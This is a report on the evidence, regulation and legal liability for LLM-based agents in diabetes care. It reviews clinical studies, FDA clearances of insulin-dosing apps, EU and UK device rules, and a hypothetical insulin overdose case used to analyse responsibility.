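People without medical training also tend to like what LLMs write. *DiaGuide-LLM* (Lundervold, 2025) collected 1,810 evaluations of diabetes answers written by GPT-4o and by health professionals. GPT-4o was rated higher for knowledge, helpfulness or empathy in 46.7% of comparisons and the professionals in 23.3%, though the differences were small. The margins of error are wide (29 to 65% for GPT-4o) and match 14 wins out of 30 comparisons, so the percentages probably describe 30 averages rather than 1,810 separate judgements.

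An answer can improve a patient's glucose only if the advice is right for that patient's body and the patient understands it, decides to follow it, is able to and keeps going for weeks. A rater who reads the text can judge whether it is clear and kind, and perhaps whether it agrees with a guideline. Kindness may make patients more willing to follow advice, including bad advice. Specialists may rate a complete answer highly even if it leaves a tired patient unsure what to do first.

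ABC4D, a bolus calculator that adapts its doses to the user, has a sensible design, but a trial did not show that it controlled glucose better than an ordinary calculator. It uses case-based reasoning, which bases each new dose on similar past situations, and not an LLM. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* reports that adults with type 1 diabetes used each calculator for 12 weeks. They accepted 78.7% of ABC4D's meal doses and 93.5% of the ordinary calculator's, a reluctance that nobody could have predicted by rating ABC4D's recommendations on paper. Daytime time in range changed by 0.1 percentage points with ABC4D and 1.9 with the ordinary calculator, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

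### Treatment plans for real patients

Real records contain combinations of illnesses and drugs that invented cases often leave out. Mondal, Naskar and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Performance and Safety of Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4 and three physicians the records of 50 people with type 2 diabetes from a private practice in West Bengal, India. Two of the researchers wrote a reference plan for each patient from American guidelines, and a third compared the other plans with it. They combined the mistakes in one score:

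error score = (missing drugs + unnecessary drugs + wrong doses) ÷ (current drugs + 1)

If a patient takes four drugs and the new plan omits one necessary drug and gets one dose wrong, the score is 2 ÷ 5 = 0.4.

| Average per plan | GPT-4 | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Missing drugs | 1.76 | 1.15 |
| Unnecessary drugs | 0.40 | 0.68 |
| Wrong doses | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| Error score | 0.46 | 0.41 |

GPT-4 left out more drugs and added fewer unnecessary ones, and both differences were statistically significant. The overall scores did not differ significantly, but every mistake counts equally in the scoring, so omitting a cholesterol tablet counts the same as adding an unnecessary sulfonylurea, which can cause dangerously low glucose.

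Mondal and colleagues separately found safety problems in eight of GPT-4's 50 plans (16%). Five plans raised the risk of hypoglycaemia. In the other three, GPT-4 continued an SGLT2 inhibitor despite repeated urinary infections, continued saxagliptin (another diabetes tablet) despite heart failure, and increased a statin despite raised liver enzymes. With only 50 patients, the true share of unsafe plans could be from about 7% to 29%. The team didn't check the physicians' plans in the same way, so GPT-4's rate can't be compared with theirs.

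A current model would probably omit fewer drugs, but the method would still be limited because a plan can differ from the reference without being wrong. The three physicians agreed only moderately with one another. No patient received GPT-4's plan, so the study can't show which differences would have mattered.

### Pilots with patients

Very few patients have tried these systems in published studies. Of the 38 studies of patient-facing agents that Zhao and colleagues reviewed, 11 concerned diabetes or its prevention. Six of the 11 used only simulated cases or datasets, and one relied on ratings by online workers. Four involved people with diabetes:

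- 24 patients and 4 specialists helped to assess an early GPT-4 assistant with retrieval.
- 28 participants took part in a study of GPT-4, DeepSeek and Kimi.
- 40 patients and 20 doctors joined a non-randomised trial of a GPT-4o voice assistant with retrieval.
- 51 adults took part in a study of 137 questions answered by ChatGPT with human moderation.

These four studies included 143 people in total. Such studies can show that patients find an answer confusing or can't operate the voice controls, which developers need to know before they run a trial. They are poor evidence about glucose because none of the four reported a physical measurement or other objective health result. Only three of the 38 studies did. One followed 50 people with high blood pressure and had no control group, one was a randomised trial in obesity, and one described a single participant's own experience.

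All four randomised trials in the review studied obesity or nutrition, and each had between 43 and 214 participants. Short studies are a particular problem in diabetes because HbA1c, the usual blood test of long-term control, reflects average glucose over about three months. A study of a few weeks can measure time in range with a sensor, but HbA1c will not yet show the full effect.

### What randomised trials have tested

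Several randomised trials of automated diabetes advice have reported results, but none of the three below is known to have tested an LLM agent.

| Software | Participants | Comparison | Result | LLM or orchestrator? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice assistant for daily basal insulin, 2023 | 32 adults with type 2 | Usual care | Better adherence (p = 0.01) and glucose control (p = 0.005) | None named |
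| AI-led prevention programme, 2025 | 368 adults with prediabetes | Human coaches | 31.7% against 31.9% met a combined goal at 12 months | None named |
| McGill insulin-dose adviser, 2025 | 84 adults with type 1 who inject insulin | The app alone | HbA1c fell by 0.55 against 0.14 percentage points in 12 weeks | No, a Bayesian statistical method |

The voice assistant is the closest example of an insulin agent that patients use themselves. *A Scoping Review of Digital Behavioral Approaches to Improve Medication Adherence* describes it as a conversational application for people who were starting or adjusting a once-daily dose. The trial measured glucose control by fasting readings, although the review lists that result under HbA1c. The results are encouraging, but each group had only 16 people. The trial was published in 2023, so its patients probably enrolled before ChatGPT was released.

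In the prevention trial, the software ran a standard lifestyle programme through a phone app and a connected scale. The combined goal required HbA1c below 6.5% plus enough weight loss, physical activity or improvement in HbA1c. *Artificial intelligence in obesity management* reports that the software met the trial's preset standard for being no worse than human coaching, though the margin of error allowed for a success rate up to 8.2 percentage points lower. More people started the automated programme than the human-coached one (93.4% against 82.7%), which may be its main practical advantage. The trial tested only the combined goal against that standard, and *AI-Driven Lifestyle Interventions for Reducing Diabetes Risk* treats the results for each part of the goal as exploratory.

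The third trial shows that dose advice can improve HbA1c. *A Bayesian decision support system for automated insulin doses in adults* reports a 0.40 percentage point difference between the groups, with a margin of error from 0.05 to 0.75. An agent could call this kind of dose adviser as a tool, but the trial doesn't show whether patients would do as well if an LLM collected the inputs and explained the dose.

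Larger improvements have come from packages with several parts. *Use of Digital Twin Technology Enabled Significant HbA1c Reduction and Medication Tapering* (Halsey, 2025) describes a trial of Twin Precision Treatment in type 2 diabetes. After 12 months, 71% of its users had an HbA1c below 6.5% while taking no glucose-lowering drug except metformin. According to Cleveland Clinic's *Randomized Clinical Trial Demonstrates AI-Supported Coaching Program Improved Outcomes*, the package included sensors and coaching, so the result can't be credited to the software alone. Neither account names an LLM.

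Control groups matter because people in diabetes studies often improve even without the intervention being tested. *Impact of an SMS intervention to support type 2 diabetes self-management* (2025) reports a trial of text messages with 742 patients. Over 12 months, median HbA1c fell from 8.1% to 7.5% in those who received the messages and from 8.0% to 7.4% in those who didn't. Without a control group, the messages would have appeared to lower HbA1c by 0.6 percentage points. An LLM pilot without one could mislead in the same way.

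### Trials of language models that are under way

Kishore and Naveaneethan found no randomised evaluation of a foundation model (a large model trained on broad data, such as an LLM) in diabetes care in literature up to December 2025. A year later, there still appears to be no completed randomised trial of these models in diabetes care that measured HbA1c, time in range or hypoglycaemia.

Randomised trials of LLMs have proved feasible in other areas of medicine. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested a tool for clinicians at 16 primary care facilities in Kenya (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial of a chatbot (*A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care*).

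A trial in kidney patients is closer to diabetes care, because these patients also have to manage their diet and medicines every day. In *Effects of a Personalized Retrieval-Augmented Generation Chatbot on Information Needs in Patients*, Hwang and Lee (2026) randomised 45 people on dialysis in South Korea, of whom 42 finished. One group used a GPT-4o chatbot personalised with their clinical values, another used a version without those values, and the third had standard care. After four weeks, patients rated their remaining need for information about medicines and diet on a five-point scale. The average was 2.93 in the group with the personalised chatbot and 3.86 in the group with the other version.

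The personalised chatbot did not do significantly better than standard care. The published effect sizes suggest that patients with the general chatbot may have ended up with slightly greater needs than those with no chatbot. The groups were too small to be sure, but the result is a reason to compare an agent with standard care as well as with a weaker version of itself. Secondary outcomes did not differ between the groups.

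The largest relevant trial is NCT07350486, or LLM-CoManage. Tundra Space's *LLM-CoManage*, a copy of the trial's registration, lists the First Hospital of China Medical University as the sponsor. The researchers plan to randomise clusters of people instead of individuals and compare LLM-supported community care with conventional care. They are seeking 6,800 adults with high blood pressure who also have diabetes or abnormal blood fats, so some participants will not have diabetes. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *LLM-CoManage* describes the intervention as "clinician-patient co-management", so the trial tests supervised use.

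Syfrah, another site that copies registrations, listed the trial as starting in June 2026 and running for about 19 months. Kishore and Navaneethan checked the official registry in August and found that the trial was not yet recruiting, so the start was probably delayed. Results are unlikely before 2028.

Another LLM trial is recruiting in two Indian districts. Clinical Trials Finder's *Assessing the Effectiveness of Large Language Model (LLM)-Enabled Nurse Treatment Planning* lists 672 participants with diabetes, high blood pressure, fever and other problems. The trial compares AI-supported treatment planning by nurses with standard physician-led care, mainly on the quality of clinical reasoning and management.

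Researchers plan to measure HbA1c in two Chinese trials, but the trial summaries refer only to "AI". *Therapeutic Efficacy and Safety Evaluation of AI in the Management of Diabetes*, on Clinical Trials Finder, describes a trial with 400 participants. The other trial, BRIDGE, is listed on Syfrah and combines a diet and medicine app with support from family doctors. Unless the researchers identify the software, readers won't be able to tell whether either result is evidence about LLMs.

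### How much harm a small study can miss

A trial can be large enough to measure average glucose and still be far too small to measure rare harm. For an average, the usual approximation is:

people per group = 16 × (standard deviation ÷ difference)²

In the McGill trial, individual changes in HbA1c had a standard deviation of about 0.8 percentage points. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 0.3 points, a similar trial would need 16 × (0.8 ÷ 0.3)², or about 114 people per group. That is more than twice the McGill trial's 42 per group, but still manageable.

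A smaller trial often can't establish even the average effect. *Artificial Intelligence in Type 1 Diabetes Management* lists a 2025 trial of a pump controller based on a neural network, not an LLM. Time in range was 66.4% with the controller and 63.9% with usual care, but the margin of error for the difference ran from about 8 percentage points worse to 13 points better. Time below 70 mg/dL was 1.6% with the controller and 0.9% with usual care. The trial couldn't show whether either difference was real.

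Severe harm is harder to study because most participants will never experience it. Suppose that 300 patients use an agent for three months and none has severe hypoglycemia. If the true risk were 1%, the chance of seeing no cases would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The study therefore can't rule out a three-month risk of up to about 1%, which would be 1,000 people among 100,000 users.

This upper limit can be estimated quickly by dividing 3 by the number of patients. If none of the 143 people in the four diabetes pilots had come to serious harm, the limit would still be about 2%. To lower it to one in 1,000, researchers would need about 3,000 patients with no serious harm.

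People who take insulin sometimes have severe lows even without an agent, so researchers have to compare the rate with the agent to the rate under usual care. If 1% of patients have a severe low under usual care and the agent doubles that to 2%, a trial needs about 2,300 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

The LLM-CoManage trial may record very few episodes of severe low blood sugar, even with about 3,400 people per group if it divides them equally. Only some participants will have diabetes, and fewer still will take insulin. The trial also randomises clusters, which gives less information than randomising the same number of individuals. Because clinicians will share in the care, even a low rate of harm would not show what happens when an agent advises patients on its own.

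## Which rules apply to these systems, and what has been authorised?

No general rule requires developers to test a diabetes agent on thousands of patients before releasing it. In the United States, the evidence the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wants depends on what the maker says the software is for, who receives its advice and how closely it resembles a product already on sale. In December 2025, the FDA cleared an app that tells patients how much insulin to take, although the app's file contained no clinical study.

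### How US law sorts health software

Software is a medical device under US law if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat, cure, mitigate or prevent a disease. Because the test depends on the product's purpose rather than its technology, the same LLM can be part of a device in one app and not in another.

Software that only encourages a healthy lifestyle counts as general wellness and needs no FDA review. In January 2026 the agency extended this policy to wearables that estimate blood pressure, glucose and similar measures without piercing the skin. According to Cooley's *FDA Opens Aperture for Wearables in Latest General Wellness Guidance* (2026), the readings must be for wellness only, pose no safety risk and not replace an authorised device. Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026) reports the agency's glucose example, in which a wearable that shows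 how food affects the wearer qualifies only if its maker specifically warns people with diabetes not to use it.

Congress also exempted some software that supports clinicians' decisions. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), in the version dated 29 January, explains the four conditions, all of which the software must meet:

1. It does not analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from a sensor system.
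2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional.
4. It lets that professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

Advice to patients fails the third condition, however good it is. Under the guidance, software that makes recommendations to patients or caregivers is a device. The fourth condition suggests that Congress drew the line there because the exemption depends on readers having the training and time to check the advice. The FDA does not assume this even of clinicians when a decision is urgent, because people rely more on automated suggestions under time pressure.

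The exemption might cover DiaSentinel, the Taiwanese system that estimates a patient's diabetes risk over the next year, because it reports to clinicians and nobody has to act on its estimates within minutes. The guidance describes a similar tool for heart disease that the FDA would not oversee, but the same tool would need oversight if it predicted events in the next 24 hours.

A device doesn't always need the FDA's permission, because the agency chooses not to enforce its requirements for some low-risk functions. It calls this policy enforcement discretion.

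### The rules applied to four products

| Product for patients | Likely US position | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|
| Meal explainer | Wellness, or a device the FDA leaves alone | Whether it advises on diabetes |
| CGM question-answerer | Device | It interprets repeated glucose readings |
| Insulin dose calculator | Device | The FDA uses it as an example |
| Agent that changes pump insulin | Device | It controls treatment |

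An app that lists the nutrients in a stir-fry is easy to classify as a wellness product. The openCHA diet agent also assessed whether a day's meals suited someone with diabetes, which ties its output to a disease. It might still avoid review, because the FDA's policy on mobile medical apps includes nutrition coaching for people with diabetes among the functions it doesn't actively regulate. The case for avoiding review is weaker if the app passes its carbohydrate estimate to a dose calculator.

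The FDA counts a single laboratory glucose result as medical information but readings from a continuous glucose monitor (CGM) as a pattern. Software that interprets the clinical meaning of a pattern fails the first condition, even when the user is a doctor. One of the agency's examples is a program that checks CGM readings every 30 minutes for possible lows and notifies the clinician. A product like CGM-Agent would also fail the third condition. A patient who asks whether 72% in range is good enough wants a clinical interpretation, which goes beyond calculating a mean.

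Companies can still pair generative AI (models that produce text or images) with a glucose sensor. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that Dexcom had added such a feature to its over-the-counter sensors in 2024. The feature analyses the wearer's data and makes wellness recommendations, and Dexcom said it did not require a submission to the FDA. Its task resembles CGM-Agent's, so the classification depends heavily on the advice the feature gives and its intended users.

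The dose calculator is the clearest case. The FDA's example calculates a bolus insulin dose from carbohydrate intake, glucose before the meal and expected activity. It does not qualify for the exemption from device regulation because the user is a patient and the decision is urgent. Both remain true if an LLM collects the numbers for the calculator.

An agent that changes insulin through a pump would probably count as an automated glycemic controller, the FDA's name for software that adjusts insulin delivery based on sensor readings. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for Insulet's SmartAdjust puts that controller in Class II, the middle of three risk classes. The FDA considered a study of 289 people before extending SmartAdjust's clearance to adults with type 2 diabetes, whereas DiabAgent has been tested only on simulated patients.

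One agent could do all four jobs. The FDA reviews only the device functions of such a product, but it also considers how the other functions could affect them. For example, if an unreviewed meal explainer gave a reviewed dose calculator the wrong carbohydrate figure, the calculated dose would be wrong.

### MODI and two other insulin apps

The FDA clears most Class II devices through the 510(k) process, in which the maker shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. The maker doesn't always need a clinical study. Since November 2025, the FDA has used this process to clear three apps that advise adults with type 2 diabetes on injected insulin.

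| | Dexcom Smart Basal | UpDoc | MODI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearance | November 2025 | December 2025 | Announced September 2026 |
| Insulin | Basal | Basal, mealtime and premixed | Basal, with or without mealtime |
| Clinician sets the dosing plan | Yes | Yes | No |
| Clinical study behind the clearance | 14 people, no control group | None | None reported |
| LLM | None named | Yes, according to the company | None named |

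MODI, from the Israeli company DreaMed Diabetes, operates with the most independence. The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli startup develops injection-based diabetes app, receives FDA clearance* describes it as a prescription app that sends new doses to the patient's phone without a physician having to configure it first or approve each change. This removes a check present in DreaMed's earlier product, Advisor Pro, which sends its treatment recommendations to health care professionals, according to the regulatory consultancy Innolitics.

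Pennic (2026) explains in *FDA Clears DreaMed MODI* that the algorithm works from CGM data and the insulin doses the patient logs. It therefore depends on the same record that lost 1.5 units in the worked example. However, adjusting a regimen between appointments allows more time to notice a gap than calculating one meal's dose. The Jerusalem Post doesn't explain how the algorithm calculates a dose and doesn't mention an LLM. MODI is most likely a conventional dosing program.

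The evidence behind the clearance is harder to find. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Safety Evaluation of MODI, an Insulin Titration Algorithm, in Adults With Diabetes* describes a 13-week trial with no control group. According to WhichTrial's copy of the registration, the trial began in May 2026 and should finish in January 2027, so its final results can't have supported the clearance announced in September. The trial also includes people with type 1 diabetes, whom the clearance doesn't cover. This suggests that DreaMed wants to widen MODI's use.

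Syfrah gives a target of 36 participants. If none of them comes to serious harm, the true risk over 13 weeks could still be as high as about 8%. The FDA may have seen other evidence, including tests that DreaMed hasn't publicised, but the clearance alone doesn't show that patients do better with MODI.

Dexcom's study was even smaller, with 14 adults. Innolitics' *Dexcom Smart Basal* reports that their time in range rose from 30.8% to 51.5% over 35 days. Clinicians accepted 96.5% of the app's 401 recommendations unchanged. Their review made the study safer for participants, but it also means the results don't show what happens when patients receive the doses unchecked.

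### Has the FDA authorised an LLM for diabetes?

In June 2026 UpDoc announced what it called the first FDA-cleared clinical platform with patient-facing LLMs. HLTH's *UpDoc Debuts First FDA-Cleared Patient-Facing Clinical LLM for Insulin Management* (2026) links this claim to the clearance of 23 December 2025. But three months after the announcement, a spokesperson for the US health department told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not yet authorised any device enabled by generative AI.

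The FDA's decision summary for UpDoc doesn't mention an LLM, so it doesn't settle whether the system uses one. According to the summary, the clinician first sets the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the glucose targets and the rule for adjusting doses. The patient then reports glucose, meals, symptoms and insulin by voice, text or a connected device. A "Conversation Service", also called the UpDoc Agent, talks to the patient, and the cloud software computes each instruction from the clinician's settings.

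Both statements could be true if the FDA regards the device as a dose calculator with a conversational front end. Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM* describes such a product, in which a locked algorithm sets the dose and the LLM handles the conversation. The FDA has cleared a patient-facing insulin app whose maker says it contains LLMs, but there is no sign that the agency has cleared one in which an LLM decides the dose. Kishore and Navaneethan's review, which extended to December 2025, likewise found no regulatory precedent for an autonomous foundation model in diabetes.

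Even when the LLM does none of the arithmetic, it can still introduce errors during the conversation. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) argues that the main danger in such a design is that the LLM will extract the wrong facts or send facts to the wrong place. For example, if the LLM misread the time of a dose, the calculator would receive the wrong time.

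The FDA's summary relies on software testing, risk analysis and studies of whether people could use the app correctly. Innolitics traces the product to the randomised trial of a voice assistant in 32 adults described in the previous section. That trial ended in December 2022, and the company said in January 2024 that its technology used GPT-4 and other LLMs. The trial supports the dosing approach but can't show how well the later models understand patients.

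### When a supplier changes the model

A maker normally needs a new FDA clearance for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. However, the maker can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes in advance the changes it may make and how it will test each one. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can make those changes without seeking clearance again.

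UpDoc has such a plan. The decision summary mentions six categories of change but lists only five:

- default settings and definitions, including the maximum dose a clinician can configure
- new insulin products
- new dosing features, such as carbohydrate counting and corrections before meals
- languages and screen design
- new ways of entering data, such as another glucose sensor or voice commands

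Every change must keep the dosing logic deterministic and pass all automated tests. Imported data must match manually entered values exactly, with no unit conversion errors. These conditions are strict for a calculator and would catch software that turned 25 mmol/L into 25 mg/dL, but they are much less useful for checking whether an LLM has understood a sentence.

None of the five categories covers replacing the LLM, so if UpDoc's supplier retired a model, UpDoc would apparently have to judge for itself whether the new one needed a new clearance. An app maker can reduce the problem by staying on one model version and repeating its tests before switching to another. This protects it less if the supplier alters a hosted model without changing its name.

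In August 2026, the FDA asked for ideas on this problem in a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which the agency says is neither draft nor final guidance. One proposal would let an LLM's developer give the FDA confidential information about the model in a master file. Filing one wouldn't authorise the model for any medical use, and the device maker would still have to prove that its product was safe and effective (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026). Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach* adds that monitoring after release might need to cover the underlying model as well as the finished device.

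The paper also proposes grading products by how much they do and how badly a mistake could hurt someone. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, lists four levels of activity, from software that directs no action to software that acts with full autonomy. A meal explainer would usually fall at the bottom, a dose calculator one level up and an unsupervised pump agent at the top. Makers would test a product on standard sets of questions, then confirm the results with real patient data, supervised use or a clinical study.

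A more contentious proposal is to accept greater uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz notes that the FDA has suggested this approach before but has been reluctant to adopt it in practice. Insulin advice is a poor candidate for it, because an episode of low blood sugar caused by bad advice looks like any other and may never be reported.

Comments closed on 19 October, and RAPS's *GenAI* counts more than 500. The FDA has yet to turn the paper into rules.

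### Health assistants that don't claim to be devices

Many people will use a general LLM assistant long before a doctor prescribes them an app like UpDoc. ChatGPT Health, released in January 2026, connects to medical records and wellness apps. OpenAI described it at launch as a support for medical care that is not intended for diagnosis or treatment. Anthropic introduced connections between Claude and users' health records and phone data the same month. Neither company presents its assistant as a medical device.

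MedTech Dive reports that commercial chatbots are currently outside FDA oversight. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* lists wellness chatbots among products whose status had become unclear, and says the 2026 wellness guidance only partly addressed the problem.

Under US law, a disclaimer doesn't settle what a product is for, because the FDA can also infer its purpose from advertising and other evidence. A company that builds an insulin calculator for patients has to show the FDA how it tested the software, but a general assistant may give patients a dose without any such review until the FDA decides to examine its purpose.

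### Utah's prescribing pilots and a federal heart-care agent

Utah has relaxed its own rules on who may prescribe. In a pilot that began in January 2026, an AI system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines for chronic conditions. Politico reported that doctors would check the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine and that the pilot excluded injectable drugs, which leaves out insulin.

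A second pilot, which began in October, allows an AI from Nolla Health to issue new prescriptions for acne. It can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. Becker's Hospital Review reported that a physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, then review decisions after the fact until the 500th patient, and check a weekly sample after that.

The stages are sensible for acne cream, but finding no serious errors in 100 patients is still compatible with a serious error rate of about 3%, and finding none in 500 with a rate of about 0.6%. Those rates would be far too high for insulin. A state also can't waive federal device law, so a similar pilot for insulin would still be subject to FDA regulation.

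The federal government is paying for a more ambitious test in heart disease, called ADVOCATE. It is run by the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health, which funds high-risk medical research. The agency wants teams to build an agent that books appointments, adjusts medicines and supports diet and exercise, using health records and data from wearables. The agent doesn't exist yet, although the title of Tech Times' *ARPA-H Funds First FDA-Authorized AI Agent to Manage Heart Care* (2026) implies that it has already been authorised. The agency expects to reduce the number of teams after a year and to take about three years to reach FDA authorisation.

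ADVOCATE could set a useful precedent because heart disease, like diabetes, needs frequent treatment adjustments between appointments. If it succeeds, it would show that the FDA can evaluate an agent that acts on a treatment plan. Using such an agent for insulin would still require separate evidence.

### Europe and Britain

The EU's Medical Device Regulation also starts from the maker's intended purpose, but it classifies software more strictly. Under Rule 11, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least Class IIa. It is Class IIb if a bad decision could seriously harm someone's health, and Class III, the highest, if it could cause death or irreversible harm. An insulin calculator could plausibly fall into either of the upper two classes. Rule 22 puts closed-loop treatment systems in Class III, so an agent controlling a pump would be in that class, whereas the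 equivalent American controller is in the middle US class. An independent body must assess devices in Class IIa or above before they are sold.

The EU's AI Act adds a second set of duties. It classes AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs this independent assessment. The maker must then manage risks, control the quality of its data, keep logs and design for human oversight. The Act also has its own version of a change plan, under which changes the maker specified at the first assessment don't require a new assessment.

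These high-risk duties don't yet bind medical devices. The Act as passed in 2024 applied them from August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to as late as August 2028. Other parts of the Act have applied to suppliers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and since August 2026 providers have had to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI. OpenAI left the EU and the UK out of ChatGPT Health's initial release.

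Great Britain still regulates medical devices under rules from 2002 that it based on older EU directives. Software with a medical purpose, such as an insulin calculator, counts as a device. But the rules put much stand-alone software in Class I, where the maker itself declares that the product complies. The government plans to move more of this software into higher classes.

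## Who is responsible when an agent gives harmful advice?

Regulators decide whether a company may sell a medical product, but if the product injures someone, a court may have to decide who pays. Deciding this is harder for an agent than for a simple device, because several companies supply the agent's parts and a clinic may offer it to patients. No court appears to have ruled on an injury from an LLM's diabetes advice, so the case below is hypothetical.

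### A hypothetical overdose

A clinic offers its patients an app that recommends mealtime insulin. The developer built the app on another company's LLM and gets insulin records from the pump maker's server. At 4:30 pm a patient takes 3 units through her pump. At 6:02 pm, with 1.5 of those units still active, she asks the app how much to take for dinner. The record of the earlier dose doesn't reach the server until 6:31 pm, so the server returns an empty list. The calculator receives a zero for active insulin, and the app recommends 8 units instead of 6.5, as in the earlier worked example. She takes the 8 units, her glucose falls dangerously low and she loses consciousness.

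| Party | What they knew | What they could have done |
|---|---|---|
| App developer | Pump records sometimes arrive late | Block the calculation when the record is out of date |
| Model supplier | LLMs sometimes fill in missing facts | Warn developers about it |
| Pump-data supplier | The server last heard from the pump at 4:05 pm | Return "history incomplete" instead of an empty list |
| Clinic | Which patients use pumps, and any earlier complaints | Ask how the app handles late data before offering it |
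| Supervising clinician | The patient's settings and weekly summaries, but not this dose | Investigate any earlier unexplained lows |
| Patient | She had taken insulin at 4:30 pm | Mention it, or check active insulin on the pump |

The developer had the best chance to prevent the injury. It chose the data source, wrote the code between the server and the calculator, and could have added an age check in a few lines. The data supplier had the next best chance, because it returned an ambiguous empty list.

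The model supplier's share of responsibility depends on how the empty list became a zero. If ordinary code converted it, the LLM played no part in the error. If the LLM entered the zero, its supplier can argue that no developer should let an LLM fill in that field.

The patient could have caught the mistake, since her pump's screen showed 1.5 units of active insulin. But she was using the app to avoid doing that subtraction herself, and the app didn't show that the record was incomplete.

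### Carelessness, defects and a clinician's duty

Her lawyer could make three kinds of claim. One is negligence, where she has to prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and injured her as a result. A court would ask how foreseeable the harm was and how easily the defendant could have avoided it, and both points count against the developer here.

Under product liability, the patient has to show that the product was defective and that the defect injured her. She doesn't have to prove that the developer was careless, so a developer that tested its app thoroughly can still lose the case.

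A clinician must give the care that a reasonably competent colleague would give in the same situation. A clinician might breach that duty by offering the app to someone who often has low blood sugar and can't feel it, but probably not by failing to correct a dose they never saw. Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019) argue in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* that this standard encourages doctors to use AI mainly to confirm what they would have done anyway, because following usual care protects them from liability even when the software's unusual suggestion was right.

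### Several suppliers, one injury

Civil courts usually ask whether a claim is more likely than not to be true. Suppose the surviving evidence leaves three explanations for the zero:

- the pump maker's server failed to flag the missing data (40% likely)
- the server flagged it, but the developer's code discarded the flag (35%)
- the code passed the flag on, but the LLM ignored it and entered zero (25%)

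One of these must have happened, but no single explanation is more than 50% likely. If the patient sues each company over the explanation that blames it, she could lose all three claims. Courts in some places relax the rule when several defendants were careless and nobody can tell which of them caused the harm. Her better argument is that the developer should have blocked the dose in all three situations, which doesn't require her to prove where the zero came from.

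Kishore and Navaneethan say it is unsettled who is accountable for a model hosted by an outside supplier, because the developer, the institution and the clinician each control a different part of the system. They recommend that contracts state who is responsible for model updates. A contract can settle who reimburses whom, but it doesn't help a patient who can't prove her case against any of the three.

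### What changes in the EU on 9 December 2026

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, removes much of this difficulty. It covers products that companies first sell or put into service after 8 December 2026, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to change their laws to comply. Older products remain under the 1985 directive, which left it uncertain whether software was a product.

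Under the new rules, software is a product whether it runs on a phone or in the cloud. The app's maker is liable for a defective component it built in or connected, and so is the component's maker. The patient can claim the full amount from either company, and the two can then argue about their shares. A digital service also counts as a component if the product can't perform one of its functions without it. The pump-data feed seems to fit, because the app can't calculate a safe dose without the insulin record.

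The European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) explains in its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the rules, that a product can be defective if it relies on an internet connection and fails to stay safe when the connection drops. A late pump record poses much the same problem.

The patient still has to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Once she shows that her claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, she only has to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. She doesn't have to explain how the AI works. The company can try to rebut each presumption.

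Companies keep some defences. A model supplier can escape liability by proving that the defect came from the app's design or the developer's instructions, which is a strong argument if the developer let the LLM enter a zero. A company can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time. Some member states may exclude this defence, and it would be hard to use here because late data is a familiar problem. The patient's compensation may fall if she was partly at fault.

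The clinic could also become liable as a manufacturer. Under the directive, anyone who puts their own name or trademark on a product counts as its manufacturer, so a clinic that rebrands the app takes on far more risk than one that recommends it. A clinic also counts as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies the app without the developer's involvement and then gives it to patients. Rewriting the prompt so that an app that explains meals also recommends doses might count as a substantial modification.

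One gap in the directive is that information doesn't count as a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that incorrect health advice didn't make a newspaper a defective product. The newspaper, published by Krone, had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A chatbot company might argue that an answer about insulin is also only information, and courts haven't yet decided when that argument holds. It looks weak for the hypothetical app, which calculated a dose from one patient's data, but stronger for a chatbot that explains in general terms how correction doses work.

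The directive also doesn't cover services as such, so claims against the clinician, or against the clinic for choosing the app badly, usually remain under national negligence law. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault easier to prove, then withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, about the gaps this left and the difficulty of assigning responsibility among suppliers. Lawmakers are split over whether to bring such rules back, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

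### The American lawsuits

In the United States, product liability is mostly state law, and courts haven't settled whether software counts as a product. FDA clearance through the 510(k) route generally doesn't protect a device's maker from product liability claims, under the Supreme Court's decision in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996).

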